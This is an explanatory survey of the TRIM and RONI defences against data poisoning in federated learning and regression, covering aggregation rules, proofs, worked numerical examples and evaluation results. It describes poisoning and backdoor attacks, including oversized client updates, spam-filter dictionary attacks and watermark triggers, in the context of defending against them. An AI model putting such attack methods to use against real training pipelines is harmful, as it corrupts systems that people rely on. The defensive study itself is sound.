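# TRIM and RONI as defences against data poisoning in federated learning

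## Data poisoning in federated learning and what the server can see

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that never leave their owners. Phones, hospitals or banks (the *clients*) each train a copy of the model on their own records and send the result to a central server, which combines everything it receives into one *global model*. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method at Google for data such as photographs and typed messages, which are often too private or too large to copy into a data centre. It has since been used for next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating for small firms at WeBank, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

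In federated learning, whoever runs the server must decide which contributions to trust without seeing the data behind them. If an attacker controls some of the clients, or has tampered with their records, those clients' contributions still arrive as long lists of numbers, like everyone else's.

*Data poisoning*, the corruption of training data so that the trained model errs, is older than federated learning. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) proposed TRIM for regression models. TRIM alternates between fitting a model and keeping only the training points that the model fits best. RONI, short for Reject On Negative Impact, comes from *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008). It drops a training example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy on held-out data. Both rules inspect individual training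 points, which a federated server does not have. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) therefore adapted RONI into ERR and TRIM into LFR, which judge a client's whole contribution.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current global model to all clients or to a random sample of them. Each of these clients trains the model further on its own data and returns a *client update*, either its new model parameters or the change in them. Some papers call this the "local model", and the two forms are equivalent here. The server then uses an *aggregation rule*, a formula that combines the client updates into the next global model.

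The server usually combines the clients' updates by taking their mean. FedAvg, introduced by McMahan and colleagues, weights each client by its number of training examples. A mean works well when every client is honest, but one dishonest client is enough to break it. Suppose ten equally weighted clients are updating a single parameter. Nine are honest and propose changes of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which add up to 9. An attacker who controls the tenth client can move the global parameter by −5 by sending −59, since (9 − 59)/10 = −5.

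*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the server combines client updates in a weighted sum with fixed, non-zero weights, a single client can make the sum equal any vector it likes. The proof is one line of algebra that solves for the attacker's contribution. To hit a target exactly, the attacker must know what the other clients will send, but without that knowledge it can still wreck the model by sending sufficiently large values.

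Adding clients doesn't help either. If the honest average is still 1, an attacker among a thousand clients sends −5,999 instead of −59. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, write that averaging offsets a single malicious client when many clients take part, but this is true only if the malicious client keeps its update to an ordinary size.

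Hence the interest in aggregation rules that tolerate some bad clients. Write m for the number of clients and c for the number that the attacker controls. Three such rules recur throughout this literature:

- The *median* takes, for each parameter separately, the middle value across clients. On the ten numbers above it gives 1.0.
- The *trimmed mean* drops, for each parameter separately, the β largest and β smallest values across clients and averages the rest. With β = 1 it gives 0.975.
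- *Krum*, from Blanchard and colleagues, picks one client update whole: the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to its m − c − 2 nearest neighbours. Here it returns one of the updates of 1.0.

The −59 barely affects any of the three rules. They also come with proofs, which require β to be at least c and below m/2 for the trimmed mean, and c to be below (m − 2)/2 for Krum. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows that when every client holds k data points and the loss is strongly convex, no rule can push the error below the order of (1/√k)(c/m + 1/√m). The unavoidable damage therefore grows in proportion to the share of bad clients, c/m. The trimmed mean attains this bound up to constants and logarithmic factors.

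Fang and colleagues object that the problem is the constants. A bound of this type can permit an error a hundred times larger without changing form, and their attack raised the error rate of a handwritten-digit classifier that used Krum from 0.11 to 0.75. An attacker doesn't need to send −59 when a well-chosen number closer to the honest range will pass. The attack's success is why they wanted another filter before the aggregation rule, which is how RONI and TRIM entered federated learning.

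### What reaches the server

To filter out poisoned data, the server can use the client updates and its own past global models, but it may not know which client sent which update. McMahan and colleagues note that aggregation does not require the sender's identity, so clients could submit updates through an anonymising network. This would help privacy but make it harder to keep a record of which clients have behaved badly.

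Comparing updates with each other works best when the honest ones are similar. They are similar when each client holds a small random sample of the whole training set, in which case the data is called *IID* (independent and identically distributed). Real client data is seldom IID. Each phone holds one person's photographs and writing, so the client datasets come from different distributions (*non-IID data*) and honest updates point in different directions. Wang and colleagues give this and the lack of access to raw data as main reasons why manipulated updates are hard to spot. An update far from the rest might come from an attacker, or from someone who types in a dialect that few other users share.

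In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) make the more general point that every client could be malicious from the server's perspective, so the system has no "root of trust". They propose that the operator collect a small clean dataset (fewer than 100 examples in some of their experiments) and train a reference model on it. ERR and LFR also assume that the server holds some labelled data, but they use it only to judge models. Data used this way is called a *validation set* (the RONI literature also uses "quiz set").

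The two rules judge data by different scores. A *residual* is the difference between a model's prediction for a training point and the value on record. For example, if the model predicts a dose of 30 mg and the record gives 34 mg, the residual is −4. A *loss* is the single number that a model is trained to minimise. In the regression models of Jagielski and colleagues, it is the average of the squared residuals plus, in most variants, a penalty on large weights. A classifier, which predicts a category rather than a number, can instead be scored by its *error rate*, the fraction of its answers that are wrong. The loss also depends on how confident the model was in each answer, so two classifiers with the same error rate can have quite different losses.

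### Routes and aims of attack

An attacker can target the global model through clients' data or through their updates. In *data poisoning*, the attacker alters, adds or deletes records on some clients, which then train on the bad data as normal. In *model poisoning*, the attacker sends a manipulated client update directly, whatever the client's data, as with the −59.

Cao and colleagues point out that any data poisoning attack can be recast as model poisoning, since the attacker can train on the bad data and send the resulting update. The reverse may not be possible, because there may be no dataset from which normal training would arrive at −59. Control over the update therefore gives an attacker at least as many options. In the experiments of Fang and colleagues, data poisoning had only limited success against the robust aggregation rules, while their model poisoning attacks did substantial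 damage. TRIM and RONI were both first developed against data poisoning, and a defence tested only against data poisoning has faced the weaker attack. However, data poisoning requires less access, since an attacker who can feed false sensor readings to an honest client doesn't need to tamper with its software.

Attacks also differ in aim. An *untargeted* attack tries to degrade the model's overall performance until it is useless. A *targeted* attack tries to produce particular errors chosen by the attacker while everything else keeps working. Nelson and colleagues demonstrated both on the same spam filter. With control of 1% of the training messages, their untargeted attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, enough to make it useless. Their targeted attack aimed to keep one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, out of the victim's inbox. Zhang and colleagues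 give the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carries a certain sticker. An attack like this, in which a trigger in the input sets off the error, is called a *backdoor*. A targeted attack can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, so a rule that scores contributions by overall accuracy may miss it.

Terms for the attacker's aim vary between papers. Jagielski and colleagues call untargeted attacks "availability attacks" and targeted ones "integrity attacks", and the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, broadly does the same. Nelson and colleagues treat whether an attack is targeted as separate from whether it affects availability or integrity. They class the bid-blocking attack as targeted, and also as an availability attack because it blocks legitimate mail. Papers also differ on which route goes with which aim. Wang and colleagues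 describe data and model poisoning as both untargeted, whereas Zhang and colleagues find that data poisoning is typically targeted and model poisoning mainly untargeted. It is safer to treat route and aim as independent and to check both in each experiment.

### Three measures of poisoning

The amount of poison can be measured in different ways. Suppose a training set has n clean points and p poisoned ones, so N = n + p. Jagielski and colleagues use the ratio α = p/n. The *poisoning rate* is the poisoned share of the whole set, p/N, which equals α/(1 + α). (Their paper prints n/N for the rate, but the formula beside it only makes sense for p/N.) With 800 clean points and 200 poisoned ones, the poisoning rate is 20% and α is 0.25. The gap between the two grows as poison is added. An α of 0.5 is a rate of one third, and an α of 1 is a rate of one half. TRIM requires α to be below 1, meaning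 that most points must be clean. Jagielski and colleagues say earlier work rarely considered rates above 20% because attackers can seldom control more than a small fraction of the data.

In federated learning the usual measure is the *compromised share*, c/m, the fraction of clients that the attacker controls. Yin and colleagues also use α for this share, so "α = 0.25" means a compromised share of 25% in their paper but a poisoning rate of 20% in the other.

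The fraction of clients that are compromised can differ from the fraction of data that is poisoned, because clients may hold different amounts of data. Yin and colleagues assume that every machine has the same number of points, but McMahan and colleagues treat unequal amounts as a defining property of the federated setting, because some people use an app far more than others. For example, two of ten clients, or 20%, might be compromised. If those two have 50 points each and the eight honest clients have 1,000 each, the attacker can poison at most 100 of 8,100 points, or 1.2%. If the compromised clients have 4,000 points each and the honest ones have 250 each, the attacker can poison up to 8,000 of 10,000 points, or 80%. The poisoning rate equals the fraction of compromised clients if all clients hold equal amounts of data and the attacker poisons everything on the compromised ones. Otherwise,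 the two match only by chance.

How much the imbalance matters depends on the aggregation rule. FedAvg weights clients by how much data they have, so in the lopsided case the attacker has 80% of the weight even before exaggerating anything. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum count each client once, so they face two bad updates out of ten. Under model poisoning, the poisoning rate p is uninformative because it can be zero even when the compromised share c is not. So one can't directly compare a graph of TRIM's accuracy against the poisoning rate with a graph of LFR's accuracy against the compromised share, even when both axes stop at 20%.

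When the server samples clients, the compromised share also varies from round to round. With 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, and a random sample of 10 per round, the attacker will hold at least half of the sample in about one round in forty. The guarantees of the median and the trimmed mean no longer hold at that level. Even a correct count of poisoned points can understate their influence. In the spam experiments, attack messages that made up 2% of the mail contained about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as the entire original dataset.

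### Names that collide

TRIM and the trimmed mean are different methods. TRIM discards whole training points that a model fits badly. The trimmed mean uses only the parameter values that clients propose, not training points or predictions. For each parameter, it sorts the proposed values, removes some from both ends, and averages the rest, so a client's value may be removed for one parameter and kept for another. Both Cao et al. and Wang et al. shorten the trimmed mean to "Trim-mean", which makes it easy to confuse with TRIM.

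Cao and colleagues use the name "Trim attack" for the model poisoning attack that Fang and colleagues designed against the trimmed mean and the median. It is neither a defence nor an attack on TRIM, so a column headed "Trim attack" in a federated learning paper provides evidence about TRIM only if TRIM or LFR is among the defences in the rows.

RONI has a similar but smaller problem. NIST describes the same rule as Nelson and colleagues, whose paper it cites, but expands the acronym as "Region of Non-Interest" instead of their "Reject On Negative Impact".

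## How TRIM separates poisoned points by their residuals

In least-squares regression, each training point pulls the fitted line towards itself with a force proportional to its residual and to the size of its inputs. A poisoned point close to the correct line therefore barely moves the fitted line, unless its inputs are extreme. A defender who knew the correct line could discard the points with the largest residuals from it, but any line fitted to the poisoned data has already shifted towards the poison. TRIM addresses this by alternately improving the line and the choice of points used to fit it.

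### The optimisation problem

As before, the training set has N = n + p points, of which n are clean and p are poisoned. Write I for a set of n points chosen from the N, θ for the model's parameters, and L(I, θ) for the loss on the chosen points. TRIM tries to solve:

minimise L(I, θ) over both θ and I, where I contains exactly n points.

The defender knows neither θ nor the right set of points, I, but either one would make the other easy to find. The defender could use ordinary regression to find θ from I, or find I from θ by taking the n points with the smallest residuals.

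Fitting a model to every possible set of n points and keeping the set with the lowest loss quickly becomes impractical. With 50 points, 10 of them poisoned, this takes about 10 billion fits. With 375 points, 75 of them poisoned, it takes about 10⁸⁰.

Without a penalty on large weights, this problem is *least trimmed squares*, which statisticians have studied since Peter Rousseeuw proposed it in 1984. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) cites a result that least trimmed squares is equivalent to a concave minimisation problem. Such problems are NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and the exact solutions the paper mentions are for benchmark datasets of fewer than 50 points. A more recent exact method, in *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (2026), uses branch and bound, which rules out whole families of subsets without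 fitting each one. TRIM searches for a good solution rather than an exact one.

### The algorithm step by step

1. Choose n of the N points at random.
2. Fit the regression model to these points.
3. Compute the residuals of all N points under this model, including the points left out of the fit, and rank them by size, ignoring the sign.
4. Keep the n points with the smallest residuals and refit the model to them.
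5. Compare the new loss with the previous one. If they are equal, stop and return the model. Otherwise, go back to step 3.

Step 3 ranks every point again in each round, so a clean point that the algorithm drops in one round can return in the next. The kept set always has n points, so each poisoned point that stays in pushes a clean one out. Jagielski and colleagues expect some poisoned points to survive, but only those so close to the clean data that they have little effect on the model. In their experiments, the algorithm stopped within a few dozen rounds.

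The alternation is older than TRIM. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) describes the same two steps, called the "C-step", in FAST-LTS, a standard algorithm for least trimmed squares. *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets* (2013) applies them to LASSO, a form of regression whose penalty sets many weights to zero. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that TRIM draws on robust statistics. They describe their main contribution as applying trimming to regression with penalties when an attacker chooses the bad points, and showing that it works better in that setting than other defences.

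### An example with five points

In a simple example, the model is a line through the origin, so its only parameter is the slope. The clean points (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4) lie on the line of slope 1. The attacker adds (4,0). The least-squares slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x². For all five points it is 30/46, or 0.652, about a third lower than without the poisoned point.

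Now run TRIM with n = 4. There are five possible starting sets, each leaving out one point.

| Point left out at the start | First slope | Size of residual at (4,4) | Size of residual at (4,0) | Point dropped after ranking | Final slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.644 | 1.42 | 2.58 | (4,0) | 1 |
| (2,2) | 0.619 | 1.52 | 2.48 | (4,0) | 1 |
| (3,3) | 0.568 | 1.73 | 2.27 | (4,0) | 1 |
| (4,4) | 0.467 | 2.13 | 1.87 | (4,4) | 0.467 |
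| (4,0) | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | (4,0) | 1 |

Three of the starts include the poisoned point, but TRIM still recovers from them. For instance, starting without (1,1) gives a slope of 0.644. The poisoned point then has the largest residual, so TRIM drops it, restores (1,1) and refits to a slope of exactly 1.

When TRIM starts without (4,4), it fails to remove the poisoned point. The first fitted line has a slope of 0.467, which is closer to 0 than to 1, so the poisoned point fits better than (4,4), the clean point directly above it. TRIM therefore leaves out (4,4) again and keeps the same four points, including the poisoned one. The loss doesn't change, so the algorithm stops with a mean squared error of 1.87. This is a *local minimum*. Neither refitting the line to these points nor choosing new points for this line can lower the loss, although a better combination of line and points exists.

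In this case, running TRIM from several random starts and keeping the result with the lowest final loss is enough. A run that reaches slope 1 has a loss of 0, which is lower than the failed run's, so the defender can choose it without knowing which point is poisoned. Each random start has a one in five chance of failing, so three independent starts all fail less than 1% of the time.

TRIM's odds of success depend on how far out the attacker can place the poison. If it sits at (8,0) instead, its larger input gives it more leverage over the slope, and four of the five starts end at a slope of 0.179 with the poison among the points TRIM keeps. Only the start that leaves the poison out succeeds. Jagielski and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the attacker's values stay within the range of the training data, which they scale to between 0 and 1. A defender who relies on TRIM should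 therefore enforce such a range.

### How Huber regression and RANSAC differ

Two older methods also try to limit the influence of bad points. *Huber regression* keeps every point but uses a loss that grows with the square of small residuals and only in proportion to large ones. This caps each point's pull without removing it. On the five points above, with the switch at a residual of 1, Huber regression gives a slope of 0.87, which is better than 0.652 but still wrong. Trimming removes the pull of the points it drops. *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* shows that a penalised version of the trimmed problem is equivalent to using a loss that stops growing beyond a certain residual.

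RANSAC fits a model to a small random sample, counts points whose error exceeds a set threshold as outliers, and tries another sample if there are too many. TRIM needs the number of points to keep instead of an error threshold.

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM, RANSAC and Huber regression on house prices with ridge regression, which penalises large squared weights. Their strongest attack multiplied the mean squared error by 60. RANSAC reduced this to 4.66 times the error of the unpoisoned model, while Huber regression more than tripled the error of the undefended model. TRIM stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model. The researchers attribute the difference to the attack, which produces points that resemble the training data instead of obvious outliers.

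Huber regression does much better against a smaller attack. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) added 2% of poison to a dataset for predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Across the models they tried, the median of the mean absolute error rose from 8.49 to 11.07. With Huber regression, the error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. Their attack takes existing records and moves the dose to the opposite end of its allowed range, which produces large residuals that Huber regression was built to handle.

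### Why the algorithm always stops

TRIM terminates after a finite number of rounds (Jagielski and colleagues, Theorem 1). Some indices in their printed proof are off by one and are corrected here. Let I₁ and θ₁ be the kept points and the model after one round, and I₂ and θ₂ those after the next.

- L(I₂, θ₁) ≤ L(I₁, θ₁), because I₂ consists of the n points with the smallest residuals under θ₁. The penalty depends only on θ₁, so it is the same on both sides.
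- L(I₂, θ₂) ≤ L(I₂, θ₁), because θ₂ is the best fit to I₂.

Together these give L(I₂, θ₂) ≤ L(I₁, θ₁), so the loss never rises. The algorithm continues only while the loss strictly falls. Each set of n points has one lowest achievable loss, so the algorithm can never return to an earlier set while the loss keeps falling. There are finitely many sets, so the algorithm must eventually stop.

The proof limits the number of rounds only to the number of possible sets, about 10⁸⁰ in the example with 375 points, which is too large to show how quickly TRIM finishes. The proof also doesn't guarantee a good final model, since the failed run above satisfies the theorem.

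### What the best subset guarantees

Let Î and θ̂ be the set and the model that solve the optimisation problem exactly, and let θ* be the model trained on the clean data alone. Theorem 2 guarantees that, when α = p/n is below 1, at least (1 − α)n of the clean points have an average squared error under θ̂ of at most 1/(1 − α) times the loss of θ* on the clean data. For α = 0.2, the factor 1/(1 − α) is 1.25.

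The proof takes three steps:

1. The n clean points are themselves one of the sets that the optimisation could have chosen. The best set can't have a higher loss, so L(Î, θ̂) ≤ L(clean, θ*).
2. Î has n points, and at most p = αn of them are poisoned. At least (1 − α)n are therefore clean. Choose that many clean points from Î and call them D′.
3. The squared residuals on D′ add up to no more than those on the whole of Î, which add up to at most n × L(Î, θ̂), since the penalty is never negative. Dividing by the (1 − α)n points in D′ gives an average of at most L(Î, θ̂)/(1 − α). By the first step, this is at most L(clean, θ*)/(1 − α).

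The proof does not depend on how the attacker chose the poisoned points or how the clean data are distributed. Earlier guarantees for regression under attack required assumptions about the data that Jagielski and colleagues say real datasets seldom meet.

In the five-point example, α is 0.25 and the clean loss is 0, so the theorem guarantees zero error on at least three clean points, which forces the slope to be 1. The failed run keeps three clean points, but its average squared error on them is 1.33. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the exact solution, or *global optimum*. Jagielski and colleagues say that TRIM finds a local minimum and that no efficient algorithm guarantees the global one. Their evidence that TRIM itself performs well is experimental.

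Even the exact solution has a weaker guarantee than the factor of 1.25 suggests, because the bound covers only some of the clean points. Suppose that, in the same five points, (4,0) is clean and the attacker added (4,4). The clean data are now (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,0), and their best slope is 0.467, with a loss of 1.87. Slope 1 still has the lowest trimmed loss, so TRIM should discard the clean point (4,0) and keep the poisoned one. Theorem 2 holds because three clean points have no error, but the average squared error over all four rises from 1.87 to 4. TRIM can't distinguish this case from the earlier one because its input is the same five points in both.

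D′ consists of clean points that passed a filter for small residuals, so the clean points that the model fits worst are the most likely to be missing. This weakens Jagielski and colleagues' argument that D′ should be representative of the clean data when α is small, and that a low error on D′ therefore implies a low error overall. Their argument would be convincing if D′ were a random sample.

The bound also scales with the loss on the clean data, so it allows large errors when those data are noisy. *On the super-efficiency and robustness of the least squares of depth-trimmed regression* (2025) gives a seven-point example in which the trimmed loss is lower for the line y = 0 than for y = x, the line that the clean points follow. The example compares the two losses directly, so a flaw in the search for the best line cannot explain the result. In a test with 160 strongly correlated points,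 30% of them contaminated, the least trimmed squares line was as sensitive to outliers as the ordinary least squares line.

### Better starting points

TRIM as published starts only once, from a random set of n points. Such a set almost always contains poisoned points, since only one of the possible sets is entirely clean. FAST-LTS instead draws small samples, each with just enough points to define a line or plane, then finds the n points closest to that line or plane and begins the alternation from them. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* reports that this gives much better first fits than drawing n points at random.

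In the five-point example, one point defines a line through the origin, and any clean point gives a slope of exactly 1, so four of the five possible one-point starts succeed. This remains true if the poisoned point moves to (8,0), where four of the five larger starts failed.

With more inputs, the initial sample must be larger and is less likely to be clean. At a poisoning rate of 20%, six random points are all clean about 26% of the time, but fifty are all clean only about once in 70,000 draws. Penalised regression can start from a smaller sample, because the penalty makes a fit possible even with fewer points than inputs. The 2013 LASSO method starts from only three points regardless of the number of inputs, and at the same poisoning rate all three are clean about half the time. Noise in three clean points can still make the first fit poor, so it is still sensible to try several starts.

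Software for least trimmed squares routinely does this. *RobPy* (2024), a Python package, runs the alternation from many random starts and returns the result with the lowest loss. The repeated runs require extra computation, which matters most for LASSO because every refit requires an iterative solver. *Fast algorithm for sparse least trimmed squares via trimmed-regularized reformulation* (2024) calls FAST-LTS "particularly slow" with this kind of penalty and proposes a different way to solve the problem.

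### When the defender doesn't know n

The defender has to tell TRIM how many points to keep, which requires knowing how many are poisoned. In the five-point example, a defender who suspects no poisoning sets n = 5 and gets the poisoned slope of 0.652. Müller and colleagues object that Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM the true number in their tests, which a real defender wouldn't have. The data may also contain no poison, in which case a defence should leave it mostly unchanged.

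Müller and colleagues poisoned three datasets at 4% and ran TRIM with guesses of the poisoning rate from 0% to 10%. The error on separate test data was higher when the guess was wrong in either direction. A guess that is too low leaves poison in the training set, while one that is too high removes clean points and some of the structure that the model needs to learn. Their defence, iTrim, runs TRIM repeatedly to search for the best guess. They tested it on 26 datasets and report that it consistently outperformed the earlier defences.

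A defender can sometimes bound the number of poisoned points, p, from the way the data arrived. For example, if all the suspect records come from one contributor, p is at most the size of that contribution. Otherwise, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, suggest assuming a poisoning rate of 20% as the worst case. They find that overestimating the rate harms their own defence, Proda, only by increasing its running time. Müller and colleagues' apparently conflicting result is the better guide because they measured error on separate test data. Wen and colleagues measured it on the points that the defence keeps. A defence that keeps fewer points can choose ones closer to the line, which lowers this error even if the model gets worse at predicting new cases.

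### A stronger attack and the Proda defence

Wen and colleagues, who include one of TRIM's designers, tried to improve on both the attack and the defence. The earlier attack picks poisoned points that maximise the model's loss on clean data, while their attack, Nopt, maximises the loss on the whole training set, including the poison already added. Nopt adjusts the poisoned points one at a time, refits the model after each change, and stops when the objective stops changing. At a poisoning rate of 20%, it produced a higher mean squared error than the earlier attack on all four datasets and all four types of regression. For ordinary least squares on bike-sharing data, the error was 0.16 with Nopt and 0.04 with the earlier attack.

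Some of this advantage may come from how Wen and colleagues measured it. They attribute the result to the model's error on the training data, which Nopt is designed to increase. If that error includes the poisoned points, their large residuals raise it even where predictions for honest cases are no worse. With Proda in place, the two attacks led to almost identical errors.

Proda replaces TRIM's single start with many small ones. It draws a large number of random groups of g points and fits a line to each group. For each line it keeps the n closest points, refits to them once, and records the mean squared error. The set with the lowest error wins. This is close to FAST-LTS with only one round of refitting per start. What Proda adds is a rule for the number of groups. If the poisoning rate is r, a group is entirely clean with probability (1 − r)^g. The chance that b groups all contain poison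 is then

(1 − (1 − r)^g)^b,

and Proda makes b large enough to bring this below 1 in 100,000.

Proda's advantage is that the defender can calculate a limit on its running time in advance. Wen and colleagues call TRIM's worst case exponential because the only proven limit on its rounds is the number of possible sets, but they don't show a dataset on which TRIM comes close to that limit. In their comparison, TRIM was faster on average, at 0.021 seconds. On the house-price data, Proda took 0.037 seconds with groups of 6 and 807 seconds with groups of 50. These times are calculated from the number of iterations and an assumed speed. TRIM also had lower error on three of the four datasets until g was large, and the two tied on the fourth.

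Proda's running time, which Wen and colleagues describe as logarithmic, is logarithmic only in the permitted chance of failure. The number of groups grows exponentially with g, and g must exceed the number of inputs, so they tested the defence on only the first three to eight inputs of each dataset. The full house-price data have 275 inputs after preprocessing, so g must be at least 276. By their formula, a poisoning rate of 20% would require about 6 × 10²⁷ groups. Jagielski and colleagues ran TRIM on data with this many inputs in a fraction of a second. Proda's guarantee is therefore practical only for models with few inputs, and Proda's test results give little reason to prefer it to TRIM with several starts.

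### Trimmed loss in deep networks

The same alternation works with any model that assigns a loss to each training example. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) extends it to neural networks under the name ITLM. Each round retrains the network on a fixed share of the examples, those with the lowest current loss.

Deep networks are flexible enough to fit both the bad examples and the good ones, a problem that linear regression mostly avoids. Once a network has fitted both, a low loss no longer indicates that an example is clean. Shen and Sanghavi observed that networks learn clean examples sooner than bad ones. In the first few rounds, they therefore stop training early, while the losses still differ, and they train fully only after the filter has removed most of the bad examples. They also restart the network from random weights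 in each round so that it is less likely to get stuck in a bad solution.

They tested ITLM on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, after giving some images the wrong label. In one experiment, 40% of the labels were wrong, and all the mislabelled images in a class had the same wrong label. Automobiles, for example, were labelled as aeroplanes. Ordinary training reached an accuracy of 62%, ITLM 81%, and training on only the clean images 90%. With random errors in 70% of the labels, the accuracies were 50%, 65% and 86%.

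ITLM also removed a backdoor. The attacker had added watermarked images equal to 5% of one class, and after ordinary training the network gave the attacker's chosen label to at least 96% of watermarked test images. ITLM reduced this to 1.3% or less, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. It discarded 2% of the training set, about four times the amount of poison. The filter performed poorly without early stopping.

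The share of examples to keep matters here too. Shen and Sanghavi set it five percentage points below the true clean share, to imitate a defender with an imperfect estimate. On a small set of handwritten digits with only 30% of the labels correct, this raised accuracy from 81% to 85%. Keeping 15% of the examples gave an accuracy of 68%, well below that of ordinary training with no filter.

Their theory complements Theorem 2 by covering the alternating procedure itself instead of the global optimum. For linear models, they prove that each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, up to an error caused by noise. This error doesn't vanish as the dataset grows, so more data won't make the procedure converge to the true parameters. The proof also relies on assumptions that Jagielski and colleagues avoid: the attacker may corrupt the recorded outputs but not the inputs, the share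 of clean data must exceed a threshold, and every large subset of the data must contain enough variety to determine the model.

Researchers are still studying trimmed losses. *Robust Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics via Least Trimmed Squares* (2026) uses the basic alternation to clean measurements before inferring the equations that govern a physical system. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026) studies a family of losses that can discard the smallest values as well as the largest, and that includes least trimmed squares as a special case.

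Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026), in *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*, ask whether the examples with the lowest losses are the best ones to train on. Their method filters at every training step instead of between full fits. It draws k examples, keeps the fraction q with the lowest losses, and updates the model on one of those chosen at random. An earlier method always used the example with the lowest loss. Haddock and colleagues found that this often stalls, because an example the model already fits almost perfectly barely changes the model. Intermediate values of q often did better than both the earlier method and ordinary training.

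Their main guarantee requires k to be more than twice the number of corrupted examples, so with 20 corrupted examples, every step needs a sample of more than 40. It also assumes that one model fits all the clean examples perfectly, which is true of the five-point example but seldom of real data. A second analysis covers smaller samples, and its result depends on the probability of picking a corrupted example. In their experiments, the best q varied with the problem and the type of corruption but was often close to the clean share of the data, which the defender usually has to guess.

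## How RONI rejects data that lowers validation accuracy

TRIM and its relatives judge a training point by how well the model fits it. RONI ignores the fit and measures what the point does to the model's answers on other data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, describe the test as follows:

1. Train a model on a base set of examples.
2. Add the candidate example to the base set and train a second model.
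3. Run both models on a validation set and count their errors.
4. Reject the candidate if the second model makes substantially more errors than the first.

These steps work for any model that the defender has the resources to retrain. Unlike TRIM, they don't require an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. But the defender must have a validation set with correct labels and must decide how large a drop in accuracy justifies rejecting data.

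RONI can use its validation set to resolve cases that TRIM can't. In the earlier five-point example, TRIM can't determine whether the attacker added (4,0) or (4,4). Suppose the defender trusts four of the points and uses them as both the base set and the validation set. If the fifth point is (4,4), adding it raises the mean squared error on the trusted points from 1.87 to 2.12. If it is (4,0), adding it raises the error from 0 to 0.91. RONI can reject the attacker's point in both cases, but only because the defender already knows which data to trust.

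### What one email does to a spam filter

Nelson and colleagues designed RONI for SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter that learns from the words and other tokens in emails. SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). Write N_S and N_H for the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) for the numbers of each that contain the word w. The raw score is

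P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / (N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w)).

SpamBayes scores each word by dividing the share of spam containing it by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate mail containing it. It pulls the scores of rare words towards a default value, then combines up to 150 of the most informative scores in a message into one number. By default, it labels a message legitimate if this number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

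The untargeted attack on this filter is the *dictionary attack*. The attacker sends emails that contain either a whole English dictionary (98,568 words in one version) or the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups. The recipient marks these emails as spam, so the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. Checking the training labels wouldn't help, because the emails really are spam.

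A single dictionary email has a larger effect on a small training set than on a large one. Suppose a word appears in a fifth of legitimate messages and in no spam, so its raw score is 0. In a training set of 10 legitimate and 10 spam messages, adding one dictionary email raises the score to 0.31. In a set of 5,000 and 5,000, it raises the score to 0.001. The effect of one email is therefore easier to detect with a small training set, which both published versions of RONI use.

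### The 2008 version

Nelson and colleagues drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the filter's initial pool of mail. They trained SpamBayes with and without the candidate email and counted the change in errors on the validation messages. They repeated this for five independent draws and averaged the results.

One test of RONI used 120 ordinary spam messages and 15 repetitions of each of seven variants of the dictionary attack. Every attack email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. Any threshold between these two values would therefore have caught every attack email in the test without flagging any ordinary spam.

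The separation is clean, but the test was small, and Nelson and colleagues call it preliminary. They could see the gap before choosing a threshold, and they didn't test legitimate messages as candidates. The figure of 4.4 is also high. About half of the 50 validation messages were legitimate, so an ordinary piece of spam could reduce the filter's correct answers on legitimate mail by nearly a fifth. Even harmless emails have large effects when the filter is trained on only 20 messages.

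### The 2010 version

Barreno and colleagues replaced the hand-picked threshold with one calculated from the data. They started with an inbox of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, and set aside 25 legitimate and 25 spam messages as a *calibration set*. From the other 950 they drew three pairs of sets, each with 100 training messages and 100 validation messages.

RONI first tests every message in the calibration set as if it were a candidate, to measure how much ordinary mail changes the filter's accuracy. It sets the threshold at the median of these changes minus three standard deviations. For instance, if the median change is a loss of 0.2 correct answers and the standard deviation is 0.6, RONI rejects any candidate that causes a loss of more than 2. The defender therefore doesn't have to guess a threshold for each new filter or mailbox.

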